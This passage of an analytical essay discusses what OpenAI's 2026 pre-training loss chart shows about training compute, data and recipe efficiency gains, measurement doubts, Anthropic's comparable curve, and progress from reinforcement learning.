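gw favors a mixture of the first two. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and make use of chips that had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. The gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 also leaves enough time for another large run. This is a plausible story that fits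 the dates, but gw presents it only as the hypothesis to beat.

Better methods can lower loss without any extra compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that over this period better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient and better model recipes made it a further 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44 times, or almost a doubling every year. The gain may be quite different at the frontier, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, and compared models on easy benchmarks instead of loss.

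What loss reflects is roughly the product of the two:

effective compute = operations × efficiency

A tenfold increase in effective compute could come from ten times the operations with the old methods, or from twice the operations with methods five times as efficient. Both would produce about the same point on OpenAI's chart, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether OpenAI's latest run used 300,000 H100e or more than a million.

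There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The test set is small, and recent models may do well on it because they trained on more code, which would exaggerate general progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the worry about code. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, and the choice of material made little difference to the results.

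Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before then. The two companies used different test data, so we can't tell from their curves which one trained with more compute.

Loss captures almost nothing of reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it describes a model before that stage begins. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

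Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a reduction in loss. At a fixed loss, the open-weight models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%) would therefore continue even if pre-training stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

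Loss shows a break in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's does. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so capability scores can rise steadily while loss stays flat and then falls. If they are right, a developer can make large changes to how it divides compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning while the trend in capabilities stays steady.

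Raschka would like OpenAI's chart to have training operations instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Even the number of operations for one model before February 2026 and one after would show how much the training run had grown, and how much of the improvement to attribute to better data and methods.
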